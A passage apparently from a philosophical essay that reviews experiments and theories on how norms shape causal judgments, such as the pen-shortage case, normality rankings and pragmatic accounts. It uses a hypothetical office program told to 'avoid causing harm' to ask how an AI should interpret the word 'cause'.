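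Danks and colleagues then gave 191 people one of the two stories from the first experiment entirely in words, saying only that "most", "few" or "about half" of the plants or people were affected. This time the moral difference appeared. When most of the exposed plants had died, or most of the exposed people had the rash, the average causal rating was 6.15 in the moral story and 4.31 in the neutral one, on a scale from −10 to 10. Two problems in the materials as printed weaken the comparison. The neutral text for "about half" repeats the text for "few", and the instructions for the moral story label the ends of the scale the wrong way round for a question about whether the liquid kills. Danks and colleagues were arguing against the claim that norms influence nearly all causal thinking. Despite these problems, their results support a narrower version of that claim.

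Danks and colleagues conclude that norms may influence only causal thinking that depends on language, which seems a little too narrow. Norms also affected adults' answers in the music-box and colliding-ball experiments, where people watched events instead of reading about them. In those experiments, people picked the cause of a particular outcome, whereas Danks and colleagues asked how strongly a kind of liquid affects a kind of plant. Norms may have little influence on how people estimate general causal strength from evidence, but much more on how they choose a cause in a single case. That would fit the pen case, where nobody doubts that the shortage depended on both people.

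### An ambiguous question or a biased judgment?

Samland and Waldmann, in *Highlighting the Causal Meaning of Causal Test Questions in Contexts of Norm Violations*, explain the results without assuming that anyone misjudged causation. The question "Did Mark cause the injuries?" can be about the mechanism that produced them or about who is accountable for them. Participants who interpret it the second way will naturally mention broken rules. Samland and Waldmann predicted that the norm effect would disappear in a task that emphasized the mechanism more. In their first experiment, participants learned the causal information trial by trial, and norms no longer influenced their causal judgments.

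Güver and Kneer call Samland and Waldmann's account pragmatic, but it differs from the claim that norms affect only which causes are useful to mention. On their account, the word "cause" has two readings and the experimenter has failed to say which one is meant. The trial-by-trial result fits this account well but does not prove it. Learning from cases changes people's evidence as well as how they are likely to understand the question, so the same result could occur if clear evidence left less room for bias.

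The main objection to the ambiguity account comes from the side-by-side experiments. Participants answered one causal question about two men, with one rating scale directly under the other, and most still gave different ratings when the rule was pertinent. Güver and Kneer ask why anyone would interpret the same question differently from one line to the next. But participants could have interpreted it as a question about accountability both times. They would then give a higher rating to the man who smoked where smoking was forbidden, and the same rating to the men with and without the green cap, which is roughly what happened.

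The ambiguity account works less well for the people who read only one story. They held Mark more accountable for an explosion because he hadn't worn a cap, and most people saw no reason for this when they saw both cases. If they took "cause" to mean accountability, they made no mistake about causation, but they still made one about accountability. Their blame ratings also suggest this.

The difference affects how one should treat the data. Suppose the designers of the office program ask people whether Professor Smith caused the shortage, and the respondents think they are being asked who is responsible for it. Their judgments need no correction, because the problem is the unclear question. The designers could instead ask separately whether the receptionist would have run out of pens if Smith had not taken one, and who ought to apologise. If people are biased in the way Alicke describes,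 clearer wording may not be enough, because someone who wants to blame Smith could also exaggerate how much difference it made that he took a pen.

This suggests a fairly direct test, close to one that Güver and Kneer propose for future work. Researchers could ask people who have read only the version with the silly rule whether the injuries would have been less likely if Mark hadn't been smoking, and compare their answers with those of people who read the version with no rule. If people agree more strongly when Mark breaks the cap rule, the violation has affected what they think happened. If it changes only their use of the word "cause", a better question will recover an undistorted causal judgment. The designers would still have to decide what to do about people who blame Mark for the explosion because he broke the cap rule.

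## Do norms belong to the concept of cause?

On the normative concept view, norms are part of what "cause" means, so people who call Professor Smith the cause of the pen shortage aren't making an error that a designer should correct. Many ordinary concepts depend on norms. Ownership, for example, depends partly on laws and agreements, so someone who knows where a bicycle is and who is riding it still doesn't know who owns it. Nobody thinks these laws and agreements distort our judgments about ownership. Defenders of the view have to show that the concept of causation depends on norms in the same way, and they have three main arguments, based on the purpose of causal judgments, on omissions and on how people use the word "cause".

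### The argument from purpose

Hitchcock and Knobe begin *Cause and Norm* by asking what judgments of actual causation are for. A causal model is enough for prediction and planning, so people could do without these judgments if the judgments only repeated some of the model's information. If they have a purpose, it must be something other than repeating that information.

Hitchcock and Knobe start from the fact that a causal model offers far too many ways to change an outcome. A student who has failed a test might have avoided the F if a lion had eaten the teacher, if gravity had suddenly weakened, or if she had drunk less the night before. All three claims may be true, but only the one about drinking deserves her attention. She needs a way to pick out the factor she should change from all those that would have made a difference, and they argue that norms provide it. When something abnormal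 happens, people imagine something more normal happening instead, and they call the abnormal event a cause if the outcome would have been different. The final premise is that abnormal factors are generally the better ones to change, and if that is true, norms give the concept of cause its value.

Hitchcock and Knobe defend that final premise separately for each kind of norm. For statistical norms, they imagine a reviewer who rejects a philosophy paper because it uses the word "and" more than three times a page. Either a different reviewer or an almost complete absence of "and" would have prevented the rejection, but only getting a different reviewer is a strategy worth using again. For moral norms, they return to the pen example. The department could make the professor follow the rule, or it could let him keep taking pens and stop the assistant from taking them. Either would prevent the shortage,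 but stopping the assistant would inconvenience someone who has done nothing wrong.

Their example for functional norms is a factory where Lauren is supposed to oil the machines and Jane is not. Lauren forgets and a machine breaks down. Jane could have oiled it, but the factory runs on the assumption that she is doing something else. Otherwise, the two women would have to check with each other every time. In an earlier study by Knobe, participants rated their agreement that Lauren caused the breakdown at 3.34 on a scale from 0 to 6, compared with 0.37 for Jane.

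Hitchcock and Knobe also needed cases in which a factor violates a norm and nobody is to blame for the outcome. They gave two such stories to 3,422 people, 327 of whom said they were philosophy professors or had a PhD in philosophy. In one, a pharmacist and a doctor both approve a drug, the doctor against hospital policy, and the patient recovers. Participants rated how much each decision caused the recovery, giving the doctor's 3.9 out of 7 and the pharmacist's 2.5. In the other, a machine short-circuits because a red wire and a black wire both touch the battery, when only the black one is supposed to. Participants gave the red wire 4.9 and the black wire 2.7. The philosophers gave the norm-violating factor 5.3 and the other factor 3.5 in both stories. The drug story is weaker evidence than the wire story, where the two wires do exactly the same thing. The doctor had to decide whether the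 drug was suitable, while the pharmacist only checked the stock, so the doctor's part may have seemed larger whatever the policy was.

The argument fits less well when either of two factors would have been enough to produce the outcome, because people then rate the norm-violating factor as less of a cause. Suppose one person is enough to set off the motion detector, and Suzy and Billy are both in the room, though Billy is not supposed to be. Removing Billy alone would have changed nothing. On an ordinary day, Billy is elsewhere and the alarm depends on Suzy, so someone looking for a strategy that works in normal conditions should look at her. That fits what Hitchcock and Knobe say about statistical norms. But Suzy is allowed to be there, so their moral reason for leaving the assistant alone seems to apply to her too.

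Also, a habit can be useful without being part of a word's meaning. Hitchcock and Knobe say that they are not offering an analysis of actual causation, and that people do not pick causes by asking which factor would be best to change. They claim only that the criteria people use are worth having. The habit might be just as useful if it governed only which causes people mention. Getting from usefulness to the normative concept view requires the further premise that the criteria for calling something a cause are the criteria for being one.

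### The neighbour's promise

The argument from omissions tries to supply that link. Halpern and Hitchcock (2015), in *Graded Causation and Defaults*, describe a homeowner who goes on holiday during hot, dry weather. Her neighbour does not water her flowers, and they die. They attribute to McGrath (2005) the view that whether the neighbour caused this depends on whether the neighbour was supposed to water them. One can set out the reasoning as follows:

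- A neighbour who promised to water the flowers and didn't do it caused their death.
- A stranger from down the road who also could have watered them did not cause their death.
- The death depended on both omissions in the same way, since the flowers would have lived if either person had watered them.
- So something besides dependence separates the neighbour from the stranger, and the obvious candidate is the promise.

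In the pen case, one could call the assistant a lesser cause. In the flower case, dependence alone would make a cause of everyone who could have watered the flowers. A person can also be singled out without having made a promise. Halpern and Hitchcock mention a neighbour who saw the flowers wilting, knew how much the owner loved them and could have watered them with almost no trouble.

Philosophers who reject the argument usually deny one of its two verdicts. Beebee and Moore hold that omissions are never causes, so the neighbour didn't cause the death either. They then need a clear line between doing something and merely not doing something, which is hard to draw. For example, if an action hero survives poison gas by holding her breath, it is unclear whether she is doing something or just not breathing. Lewis and Schaffer accept omissions as causes, but they then have to count the stranger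 and everyone else on the street as causes too. Dowe and Hall give omissions a secondary causal status, which by itself doesn't distinguish the neighbour from the stranger.

All of these philosophers can still say that only the neighbour broke a promise, and that people mistake this difference in fault for a difference in causation. So the argument works only for someone who thinks both verdicts are literally true. Many people do seem to find them obvious, but people have also called the verdict about the professor obvious, and defenders of the bias view still attribute that verdict to bias.

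### "Caused" and "is responsible for"

Sytsma and colleagues argue from how people use the word "cause". On their *responsibility view*, as Güver and Kneer describe it, someone who says "Mark caused the accident" means something close to "Mark is responsible for the accident". Calling Mark responsible in this sense is a normative evaluation that depends partly on what he was supposed to do. So people who consider a relevant broken rule when deciding what caused the accident are using the word correctly.

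Judgments of causation and moral responsibility are indeed closely correlated. When Güver and Kneer showed people two versions of their festival story side by side, the correlation between the two ratings was 0.82 for the man who broke no rule and 0.79 for the man who smoked where smoking was forbidden (1 would be a perfect correlation). But we would expect this on other views too. People may infer responsibility from causation, or a wish to blame may raise both ratings.

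Güver and Kneer also cite a finding by Kirfel and Phillips that better distinguishes the responsibility view from the argument from purpose. People who broke a norm without knowing it got no higher causal ratings than people who followed it. The responsibility view predicts this, because people who break a rule innocently are usually not responsible for what follows. The argument from purpose doesn't obviously predict it, because telling people about a rule is especially useful when they don't know it.

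The view has two problems. It requires a connection between the broken rule and the outcome, which implies that the effect of silly norms is a mistake. It also has trouble explaining judgments about wires and dice. Sytsma calls responsibility judgments "broadly moral evaluations", and nobody evaluates a red wire morally. English speakers do say that a rusty pipe is responsible for a leak, but there "responsible" may just mean "the cause". If "responsible" can mean that, then saying that "cause" means "responsible" doesn't explain much.

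### Ranking worlds by normality

Halpern and Hitchcock formalize the normative view, starting from a definition Halpern developed with the computer scientist Judea Pearl. Roughly, one event caused another if both happened and the second would not have happened without the first, perhaps with some other facts held fixed, as in the case of the backup poisoner. A *world* is an assignment of a value to every variable in the causal model. A *witness* is a world that shows this dependence because the candidate cause is changed and the outcome does not occur.

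To this they add an ordering of worlds by normality, where s ⪰ t means that world s is at least as normal as world t. Some pairs of worlds may be incomparable, for instance when each is more normal than the other in a different respect. A witness now counts only if

witness ⪰ actual world.

People can discover a cause by imagining something abnormal replaced with something normal, but not the other way round. If several factors pass this test, the best cause is the one with the most normal witness, meaning the imagined scenario that shows the outcome depended on that factor. Factors can therefore be causes to different degrees.

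For the pen case, write each world as (C, A, E), for the professor's act, the assistant's act and the shortage.

| World | What happens | Role |
|---|---|---|
| (1, 1, 1) | Both take pens and the receptionist runs out | Actual world |
| (0, 1, 0) | Only the assistant takes a pen | Witness for the professor |
| (1, 0, 0) | Only the professor takes a pen | Witness for the assistant |

In (0, 1, 0), only the assistant takes a pen, so everyone follows the rule. That makes this world more normal than the actual one, so the professor's act is a cause. In (1, 0, 0), only the professor takes a pen, which still breaks the rule. Halpern and Hitchcock say only that this world is less normal than (0, 1, 0), so people should be more inclined to name the professor than the assistant as a cause.

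Whether the assistant's act is a cause at all also depends on how we choose to rank taking a pen against leaving it. In the story, assistants typically take pens. If that makes leaving one less normal, then (1, 0, 0) is less normal than the actual world, and the assistant's act fails the test. If taking a pen and leaving it are equally normal for an assistant, the act is still a cause, though a worse one. The same choice would determine whether the office program, which also takes a pen with permission, causes any harm.

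Ranking candidate causes against each other also helps explain a result from Sytsma and colleagues' pen experiments. Halpern and Hitchcock report that the assistant's average rating rose from 2.51 to 3.53 when the professor was also allowed to take pens, even though the assistant did the same thing in both cases.

The method also handles omissions. *Actual Causation and the Art of Modeling* (Halpern and Hitchcock, 2010) gives the example of a hospital with 100 doctors, where the doctor assigned to treat Billy forgets and Billy stays ill. It ranks the possible worlds, with lower numbers for more normal ones. The actual world, where a doctor is assigned but nobody treats Billy, has rank 2. A world where the assigned doctor treats him has rank 1, so that doctor's failure is a cause. A world where another doctor steps in has rank 3, so the failures of the other 99 are not causes.

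None of this changes the equations, which still describe the same dependencies. Halpern and Hitchcock can therefore accept that actual causation, on their account, is partly subjective, socially constructed, value-laden, context-dependent and vague. They think people who object to this should look for objectivity in the equations instead.

### Who chooses the ranking?

Their reply leaves a lot to the modeller's choice of ranking. Halpern and Hitchcock admit that a modeller can make any claim of actual causation false by ranking the actual world as more normal than every possible witness. In the pen case, ranking the worlds purely by what usually happens is enough. Both groups usually take pens, so the actual world is more normal than either witness, and on this ranking nobody caused the shortage.

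The ranking only adds a condition to the original definition, so a modeller can use it to remove causes but not to add them. But removing causes is dangerous when a program has been instructed not to cause harm, because under a convenient enough ranking, nothing the program did would count as causing harm.

Halpern and Hitchcock reply that one has to defend a ranking with reasons. Psychological research gives some idea of what people treat as normal, and the law has standards of its own. If a seat belt breaks in a fatal crash and didn't meet the legal standard, a court could judge it a cause of the death. If the belt met the standard but broke under extreme force, the court would blame the circumstances of the accident. Halpern and Hitchcock don't expect such reasons always to single out one ranking.

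*Graded Causation and Defaults* points out that a rule such as "don't cause problems" is useless for ranking worlds, because we must know who caused the problem before we can tell who broke the rule. "Avoid causing harm" is the same kind of rule, so the office program would need other norms, such as the department's policy on pens, before it could apply its own instruction.

Even careful modellers will run into conflicting norms. The philosopher Jonathan Livengood asked Halpern and Hitchcock about a homeowner who asks a neighbour known to be unreliable to water the flowers. She would let the homeowner down by not watering them, but everyone expects her not to. If the expectation takes precedence, people could apparently escape responsibility by cultivating a reputation for negligence. Halpern and Hitchcock suspect that people would consider the neighbour no less culpable but somewhat less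 of a cause, and would assign some causal responsibility to the homeowner for choosing her.

People also disagree about the norms themselves. Hitchcock and Knobe cite an experiment in which pro-life and pro-choice participants made different causal judgments about acts intended to bring about the death of a fetus. With a normality ranking, we can say that both groups understood the situation in the same way and judged competently, each by its own norms. That may be good psychology, but it gives a value learner an incomplete concept of cause, which different people complete with different norms.

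McDonald thinks the conflict undermines any attempt to build norms into causation itself. One could say that each case has one right set of norms, but which set is right would depend on human interests. One could instead say that causation is relative to a set of norms, but many norms are human conventions. Either way, what causes what would depend partly on how people think.

Bebb (2021), in *A New Normal for Accounts of Causation*, defends the normative view. He argues that norm-sensitive judgments are competent uses of the concept of cause, and that bias or conversational habits explain them less well. But he objects that existing accounts rely on normality without saying what it is, and he develops his own analysis. Hitchcock and Knobe's suggestion that people blend all norms into one overall sense of normality doesn't supply the missing analysis, because the blend can be a bad one. Halpern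 and Hitchcock give the example of schools that forced left-handed children to write with their right hands, as if what most people do were what everyone ought to do.

### McDonald's two replies

McDonald is willing to grant that the mature human concept of causation is normative, but denies that this makes causation itself normative. A theory of causation should agree with people's judgments about cases. It should also give causation the features people take it to have, including that it would go on in much the same way if humans had never evolved. A theory that includes departmental rules agrees well with the judgments but doesn't make causation independent of humans in this way. McDonald's proposal that causation holds relative to a background set of possibilities is meant to meet both requirements, because norms affect only which of the resulting causal relations people attend to.

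This seems a good answer to the metaphysical question, but it helps a designer less. To avoid causing harm, a program that knew every one of these relations would still have to choose which possibilities to judge causation by, and people use norms to make that choice.

McDonald also replies to the argument from purpose, which says that the concept of actual causation cannot be about a non-normative relation because only a normative concept would be useful. McDonald objects that people need not have acquired the concept because it was useful. It may come from the way children learn about causes. In Michotte's 1946 experiments, one shape moves up to another and stops, and the other moves off. People see the first shape launch the second unless the gap or delay is too large. Contact and timing are visible in a single event, but norms always concern types, either how often a type of thing happens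 or what people of a certain kind may do. A child could therefore learn that one ball moved another without any idea of what is normal. McDonald proposes that adults still refer to the relation they picked out as infants and have only learned more ways to recognise it.

McDonald presents this as a developmental hypothesis, supported by evidence that the earliest causal learning relies on such cues. Even if it is true, it does not count against Hitchcock and Knobe's own claim, because they say in a footnote that they are not explaining how people came to have these criteria. A concept can be worth keeping for reasons unrelated to its origin. Norms also matter most when there are several candidate causes, and the launching displays contain only one obvious cause. A concept learned from them gives no guidance about whether to name the professor or the assistant.

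### Does removing norms change the subject?

If the ordinary concept of cause is normative, there is a direct argument for copying. People care about who causes harm in their own sense of "cause", and norms help determine what counts as a cause in that sense. An AI that removed the influence of norms would be tracking a different relation from the one people care about, rather than correcting an error. Ownership also depends on norms. If an AI instructed to respect property discarded laws and agreements as distortions, it would protect whoever was holding a bicycle, even a thief.

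The weak step is the inference from people's concept to what they care about. We can know exactly what people mean by a word without knowing what they value, because people can value something under a confused concept. For example, people once blamed malaria on night air and closed their windows against it. Suppose a servant was told to keep out the night air but knew that mosquitoes spread the disease. Hanging a net and opening the window would violate the order as the household understood it, but would still protect their health, which was the purpose of the order.

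The three arguments for the normative view suggest different answers to whether "cause" is more like "night air" or more like "ownership." Under the argument from purpose, it is close to "night air." That argument says a norm-laden concept is valuable because it points to sensible things to change. A program that could compare the possible changes directly, including their side effects and whom they would inconvenience, could serve that purpose without the concept. It might even do better, since Hitchcock and Knobe concede that people's criteria won't always find the best intervention. The program would still need norms to evaluate the changes, but not to decide what caused what.

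The responsibility view suggests the opposite. If "avoid causing harm" means roughly "don't be responsible for harm", then a program that interprets it only in terms of dependence has misinterpreted the instruction, much as the other program misinterpreted property. The flower case is less clear. The homeowner surely cares about the promise, but perhaps a program could account for this by recording that the neighbour broke a promise and that the flowers would have lived if she had kept it. Or the homeowner's complaint may be precisely that her neighbour killed her flowers, which those two separate facts don't fully capture.

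People's behavior on reflection is some guide, since the household would stop worrying about night air once it learned about mosquitoes. When Güver and Kneer's participants compared two cases side by side, most ignored silly norms, so correcting for those norms would hardly change the subject. Relevant norms still affected their ratings. But the participants rated causes, and nobody asked them whether they would still care who "the cause" was after learning separately what the outcome depended on and who had broken a rule.

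If McDonald is right about causation, even a program without norms would still be tracking causation, but relative to possibilities that people tend to ignore. If asked whether taking a pen would cause a shortage, the program could answer yes, given what Professor Smith is about to do. The receptionist might not put it that way, but she would probably want to know that taking the pen would leave her short.

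## Is naming the cause only a matter of what is useful to say?

On the pragmatic view, the professor's act and the assistant's act are equally causes of the pen shortage, and people name the professor because that is the useful thing to say. The philosopher David Lewis gave the best-known statement of this view. His 1973 theory defined causation by whether the effect would have happened without the cause. Lewis noticed that people pick out causes that are abnormal, under human control, good or bad, or just what they want to talk about. He wrote that he had "nothing to say about these principles of invidious discrimination"; he wanted to know what makes something one of the causes at all.

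In *Causal selection and egalitarianism*, Bebb and Beebee call a concept of causation egalitarian if it treats every cause as equally a cause. Under such a concept, the author's hitting "send", the electricity reaching the laptop, the oxygen in the room and the Big Bang are all equally causes of an email being sent. Bebb and Beebee ask whether the ordinary concept is egalitarian mainly because they want to know whether causation itself is independent of human interests. Lewis drew conclusions about causation from the ordinary concept by assuming that ordinary opinions are mostly correct. If the ordinary concept turned out to depend on norms, causation might still be independent of them, but nobody could show this by analysing what people mean.

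An egalitarian concept has obvious uses. A court may need to establish what a defendant's negligence led to before it decides whether he is culpable. Someone who judges acts by their consequences also needs a neutral way to work out what the consequences were. These are reasons for wanting such a concept, but the experiments seem to show that people don't have it.

### What the experiments asked

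Bebb and Beebee think the experiments are less decisive than they look, because the ratings may measure what people are willing to assert rather than what they believe. If a driver low on petrol asks for the nearest station and you mention one you know is closed, your answer is true but misleading. The participants who rated the assistant in the pen study may have been avoiding a similarly misleading answer. Agreeing that the assistant caused the problem would suggest that the assistant had done something wrong, and they could not add "but the assistant was allowed to" on the rating scale.

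The wording of some studies makes them weaker still. In 1992, Alicke asked participants to name "the primary cause" of an accident, which people can do while believing the accident had many causes. The people who watched the films of colliding balls had to choose a single cause, so they couldn't say there were two. "Smith caused the problem" is harder to explain away, though some people may hear it as "Smith was *the* cause". Bebb and Beebee would prefer researchers to ask whether Smith was *a* cause.

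Clarke and colleagues came close to that in 2015. In their story, one driver runs a red light and collides with Greta, who has broken no rule. Participants rated whether each driver was "one of the causes". Some were first reminded that the collision had many causes and wouldn't have happened if Greta hadn't driven into the intersection. The broken rule still affected the ratings, and the reminders made no difference. Only 38% agreed even slightly that Greta was a cause. Bebb and Beebee reply that participants who consider one candidate at a time may still hold back from naming a cause that isn't the most salient.

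In an unpublished study by Wesley Buckwalter, a computer deletes emails when two people are logged on, and one of them isn't supposed to be. More than 90% of participants said that the emails were deleted because both people had logged on. This seems to support egalitarians, but "both" may not mean "each". Bebb and Beebee describe a comparison by Alex Kaiserman, in which Alice and Bob surround a tree by holding hands, although neither surrounds it alone. Someone could likewise think that the two people together caused the deletion without thinking that each of them did.

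The other study, by Knobe and Fraser, tested the pragmatic view directly. Participants read about a witness in a conversation where mentioning the rule-breaker would have been beside the point. They rated which explanation it would be appropriate for the witness to give and, separately, which one the witness believed. They thought it appropriate to mention the person who had followed the rules, but when asked what the witness believed, they rated that person much lower than the rule-breaker. Bebb and Beebee concede that this is a bad sign for egalitarians, though the study was very small.

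The evidence so far seems to count somewhat against the pragmatic view, but doesn't refute it. The alternative is odd too, because if people sincerely deny that the assistant caused the problem, it is unclear what they think taking the pen did. "Causally relevant factor" is a technical term, and English seems to have no everyday phrase for something that contributed to an outcome in this way without being a cause of it.

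### How norm effects could follow from helpful speech

A pragmatic account also has to explain why speakers' interests would lead them to name the abnormal factor when the outcome needed both factors, but the normal one when either was enough. Harding, Gerstenberg and Icard (2025), in *A Communication-First Account of Explanation*, derive this pattern without putting norms into the meaning of "because". They assume that an explanation is true whenever it cites an actual cause, in an egalitarian sense of "cause", so norms can affect only which true explanation a speaker gives.

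In their example, a house with a thatched roof burns down during a drought, and Bob asks Alice why. He knows about the roof and the drought but not how fires start, so he considers four possibilities: only the roof mattered, only the drought mattered, the fire needed both, or either would have been enough. If Alice says "because the roof was thatched", he can rule out that only the drought mattered, and if she says "because there was a drought", he can rule out that only the roof did.

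Alice knows the answer, but she doesn't know what Bob plans to do with it. Harding and colleagues suggest that she imagines him playing a *manipulation game*. Bob picks one factor to change before he knows what circumstances he will face, and he scores a point if changing it changes whether there is a fire. His expected score is therefore the probability that his choice makes a difference:

| Factor Bob changes | Fire needs both | Either is enough |
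|---|---|---|
| Roof | P(drought) | 1 − P(drought) |
| Drought | P(thatch) | 1 − P(thatch) |

If a fire needs both a thatched roof and a drought, changing the roof matters only when there is a drought. If either is enough, changing the roof matters only when there is no drought. Suppose 10% of roofs are thatched and there is a drought 90% of the time. When a fire needs both, Bob scores 0.9 on average by changing the roof and 0.1 by changing the drought. When either is enough, he scores 0.1 by changing the roof and 0.9 by changing the drought.

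If Bob starts out thinking that the four possibilities are equally likely and Alice mentions the roof, three are left. Averaged over those three, changing the roof works with probability (1 + 0.9 + 0.1)/3, or two-thirds, and changing the drought works with probability one-third. So he will change whatever she names. If the fire needed both factors, she helps him most by naming the thatched roof, which is rare. If either alone was enough, she should name the drought, which is common. These are the inflation and deflation that Icard and colleagues found, and Alice has said nothing false in either case.

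A listener who expects this can learn more from an explanation than its literal meaning. Suppose Bob knows that thatch is rare and hears Alice blame the roof for the fire. He should think it more likely that the fire needed both the thatch and the drought than that either would have been enough, because if either had been enough, she would have mentioned the drought. Harding and colleagues cite experiments by Kirfel and others in which people make such inferences.

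The derivation covers only statistical norms, and it isn't obvious how to extend it to the pen case. Professors there take pens as readily as assistants do, so Alice has no statistical reason to name Professor Smith. Assuming that her listener would rather enforce the rule than stop the assistants would give her a reason, but it would also favour naming the rule-breaker when either act was enough, and people then do the opposite. Harding and colleagues could instead follow Icard and colleagues and treat a forbidden act as if it were improbable. Alice would then be choosing her words for circumstances her listener is unlikely to meet, so it would be harder to defend her explanation as helpful.

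The experiments also differ from the model. Participants usually rate statements for a researcher who already knows the whole story, and nobody has asked them for help. Harding and colleagues suggest that people judging causal strength imagine speaking to a listener like Bob, which may be true but is a substantial extra claim about psychology.

### No single concept of cause

In his 2026 preprint on causal selection, Woodward takes a position between Lewis and the normative concept view. He agrees with Lewis that people make causal judgments that involve no selection. But he denies that a single egalitarian concept underlies them all, and he thinks Lewis was wrong to treat selection as unsystematic.

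On his account, people ask many causal questions about the same situation. They may want to know a drug's total effect on a patient, its effect by one particular route, or whether it made a difference on one occasion. They may also ask which of several factors to single out as the cause. People's interests determine which question they ask, but that question can still have an objectively correct answer. Norms may matter only to the question of which factor to single out. For example, whether a poison killed someone doesn't depend on how often people swallow it.

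Woodward gives the same reply to Bebb and Beebee, who worry that if norms help determine which events are actual causes, causation cannot be independent of us. He thinks the worry arises only if we treat judgments of actual causation as more basic than other causal judgments, and he sees no reason to do that.

Woodward's main example of an actual-cause judgment that norms don't affect is the case in which Suzy's rock reaches the bottle before Billy's. The unpublished experiments he cites, by Patricia Cheng and colleagues, used simulated collisions and found no effect of how common each event was. Woodward says that permission to throw makes no difference either, but he cites no experiment on that. If the result holds up, it is awkward for Halpern and Hitchcock's ranking of worlds, because a throw that Suzy makes every day could fail their test and not count as a cause.

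The rock-throwing case is less informative about the pen case because Billy's rock never reached the bottle, so only one throw was relevant and norms had nothing to select between. Woodward also expects that people who single out one of two necessary factors would usually agree that the other was a cause too, though he knows of no published experiment on this. The collision with Greta is close to such a test, and most participants did not agree. However, Woodward was thinking of rare factors, not broken rules.

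### Three reasons to select, and where people depart from them

Woodward considers three goals that selection might serve. One is to find causes that combine necessity and sufficiency, as Icard and colleagues' measure does. He is impressed by the measure's predictions but wants to know why it works. The computer scientist Judea Pearl had already defined a probability that a cause is both necessary and sufficient. Pearl's measure gives necessity more weight when the cause is common, whereas Icard and colleagues' gives it more weight when the cause is rare. Only theirs yields deflation. That is a good reason to prefer it as a description of how people judge causes, but it doesn't explain why anyone should judge them that way.

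Another possible goal is to find the best point of intervention, which is close to Hitchcock and Knobe's argument from purpose. Suppose a dropped match sets dry leaves on fire. Someone who wanted to start another fire should bring a match, because the leaves will probably be there anyway. Someone who wanted to prevent one could remove either. Either way, the match is at least as good a target as the leaves. Suppose instead that a common disease and a rare one are each enough to kill. Someone who wanted to prevent deaths should target the common disease, while someone who wanted to cause them would have no reason to prefer either. This account reproduces both patterns, but it is based only on how often the factors occur. Lightning, for example, is rare but nearly impossible to control, and Woodward suggests testing whether controllability also affects which cause people select.

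The third goal, an idea he credits to Cheng, is to attribute an effect to its most likely source. If a patient's symptoms could come from either of two diseases, a doctor with no other information should suspect the more common one. When a fire needs both a match and dry leaves, people would have to ask instead why there is usually no fire. The most likely answer is that there is usually no match, so they name the match. Woodward admits it is puzzling that people would reason this way when they already know both factors were present.

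People's judgments do not always fit these goals. Gerstenberg and Icard (2020) showed participants animations in which two balls had to get past blockers to knock a third through a gate. When both were blocked, either blockage was enough to keep the third ball out, so the necessity-sufficiency measure favours naming the ball that is usually blocked. Participants chose each ball about half the time. The manipulation game appears to make the same wrong prediction, since unblocking the usually blocked ball is more likely to change the result. Woodward points out that indifference would make sense if people were asking how to bring about the same failure again, because blocking either ball would be enough. But if the goal can be chosen after seeing the answers, the theory is hard to refute.

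A mismatch can also mean that people are selecting badly. Woodward imagines a malnourished patient who dies of an infection. Malnutrition alone wouldn't have killed her, but it would have in combination with any of a large number of infections. A coroner will probably record the infection she had. The necessity-sufficiency measure also favours that infection, because it is rarer than malnutrition. But if it had been prevented, she might have died of another, whereas feeding her would have protected her against them all. Woodward knows of no experiments on cases like this, but he thinks there are good reasons to name the malnutrition, whichever cause people actually choose.

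This lets a designer criticise the causes people select without claiming that "cause" is a purely descriptive word. If death certificates are meant to help prevent deaths, a certificate that names the infection may serve that purpose badly.

### Does "pragmatic" mean "unimportant"?

The death certificate also shows why it is a mistake to call the selection of one cause merely pragmatic. Every factor on a list of the patient's causes of death would be a real cause, but officials who read only "infection" on thousands of certificates may spend money on the wrong thing.

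What a speaker leaves out can also matter. In another of Harding and colleagues' examples, Bob forgot Charlie's birthday last week and is now late to meet Charlie. He asks Alice why Charlie is cross, and she says, "Because you were late." Bob already knew that his lateness was a cause, but he can infer from her answer that the birthday wasn't, since she would otherwise have mentioned it. He will then apologise only for being late. If Charlie was cross about both, Alice's answer was true but misled Bob into leaving the birthday out of his apology.

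A rating may also reflect more than a choice of what to mention. In *Degrees of Token Causality*, Illari, Lagnado and Kleinberg argue that people think of causes as stronger or weaker even in a single case. They are replying to philosophers, including Sartorio and a group that includes Beebee, who think that apparent degrees of causation are really degrees of something else, such as confidence. In experiments by O'Neill and colleagues (2022) about businesses dumping waste, some participants were completely confident that a business was a weak cause. So an intermediate rating need not express doubt or reluctance to speak.

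An egalitarian can accept much of this. If one company emits 80% of a river's pollution and another emits 20%, we naturally say that the larger polluter contributed more, though both can still be causes. But that difference is in how much each company emitted. Smith and the assistant each took one pen, so a measure based on amounts would not distinguish them. Illari and colleagues defend degrees because they help people choose among the many causes of something like low blood sugar, and they explicitly take no position on what causation is.

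### What an AI would do on this view

If the pragmatic view is right, an AI can make its decisions using all the causally relevant factors and select among them only when it explains something. If someone asked the office program why the pens had run out, it could suit its answer to the listener. It might mention Smith to the head of department, who can enforce the rule, and the small stock to whoever orders supplies. It would have to be careful about leaving out its own part, because a receptionist told only about Smith might reasonably conclude that the program had taken no pens.

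Even if the program follows people's norms when it speaks and ignores them when it predicts, norms are likely to affect how it interprets instructions. This limits the appeal of that division of labour, which makes the choice between copying and correcting look less stark. If a person tells the program to "avoid causing harm" and every relevant factor is equally a cause, the instruction taken literally covers any act without which some harm would not have occurred, however remote or innocent the act. The person almost certainly meant something narrower, and to work out what, the program has to interpret their words as a sensible listener would.

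Harding and colleagues' model can show how a helpful speaker passes on a judgment about blame, but it takes the judgment itself for granted. They distinguish questions about what to do next from questions that look back, especially those about responsibility, and they derive the norm pattern for the first kind. The model can still describe a conversation about blame. For instance, if Bob finds that someone has drunk his milk and wants to confront whichever roommates took it, and two of them did, Alice should name both. The model could also explain why people name Smith to a receptionist who wants to know whom to complain to, but one would first have to specify that complaining to Smith is appropriate and complaining to the assistant is not.

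Degrees of causation would not supply that judgment either. Illari and colleagues agree with their opponents that how much someone contributed to an outcome does not determine how responsible they are. So if the receptionist asks who owes her an apology, the program needs a standard for blame as well as a list of causes. It could say that Smith owes her one because he helped cause the shortage and broke a rule in doing so. As with the neighbour's broken promise, though, those two facts may not capture her whole complaint.

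## Can harm and responsibility be defined without norms?

A designer might hope to leave norms out of the office program's instructions. The program would use its causal model and a measure of how well off each person is, and count an act as harmful if it made someone worse off. On the *counterfactual comparative account*, a well-known philosophical definition of this kind, an act harms a person if and only if she would have been better off, on balance, without it. The definition doesn't mention rules, duties or what usually happens. In the pen case, the receptionist would have had a pen if either person had left one, so Professor Smith and the assistant both harmed her, regardless of the department's rule.

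The account has problems, though, and the philosopher Ben Bradley regards two as very serious. One concerns harms that preempt other harms, and the other concerns failures to benefit someone. Bradley concluded that philosophers should replace the notion of harm with less problematic ones.

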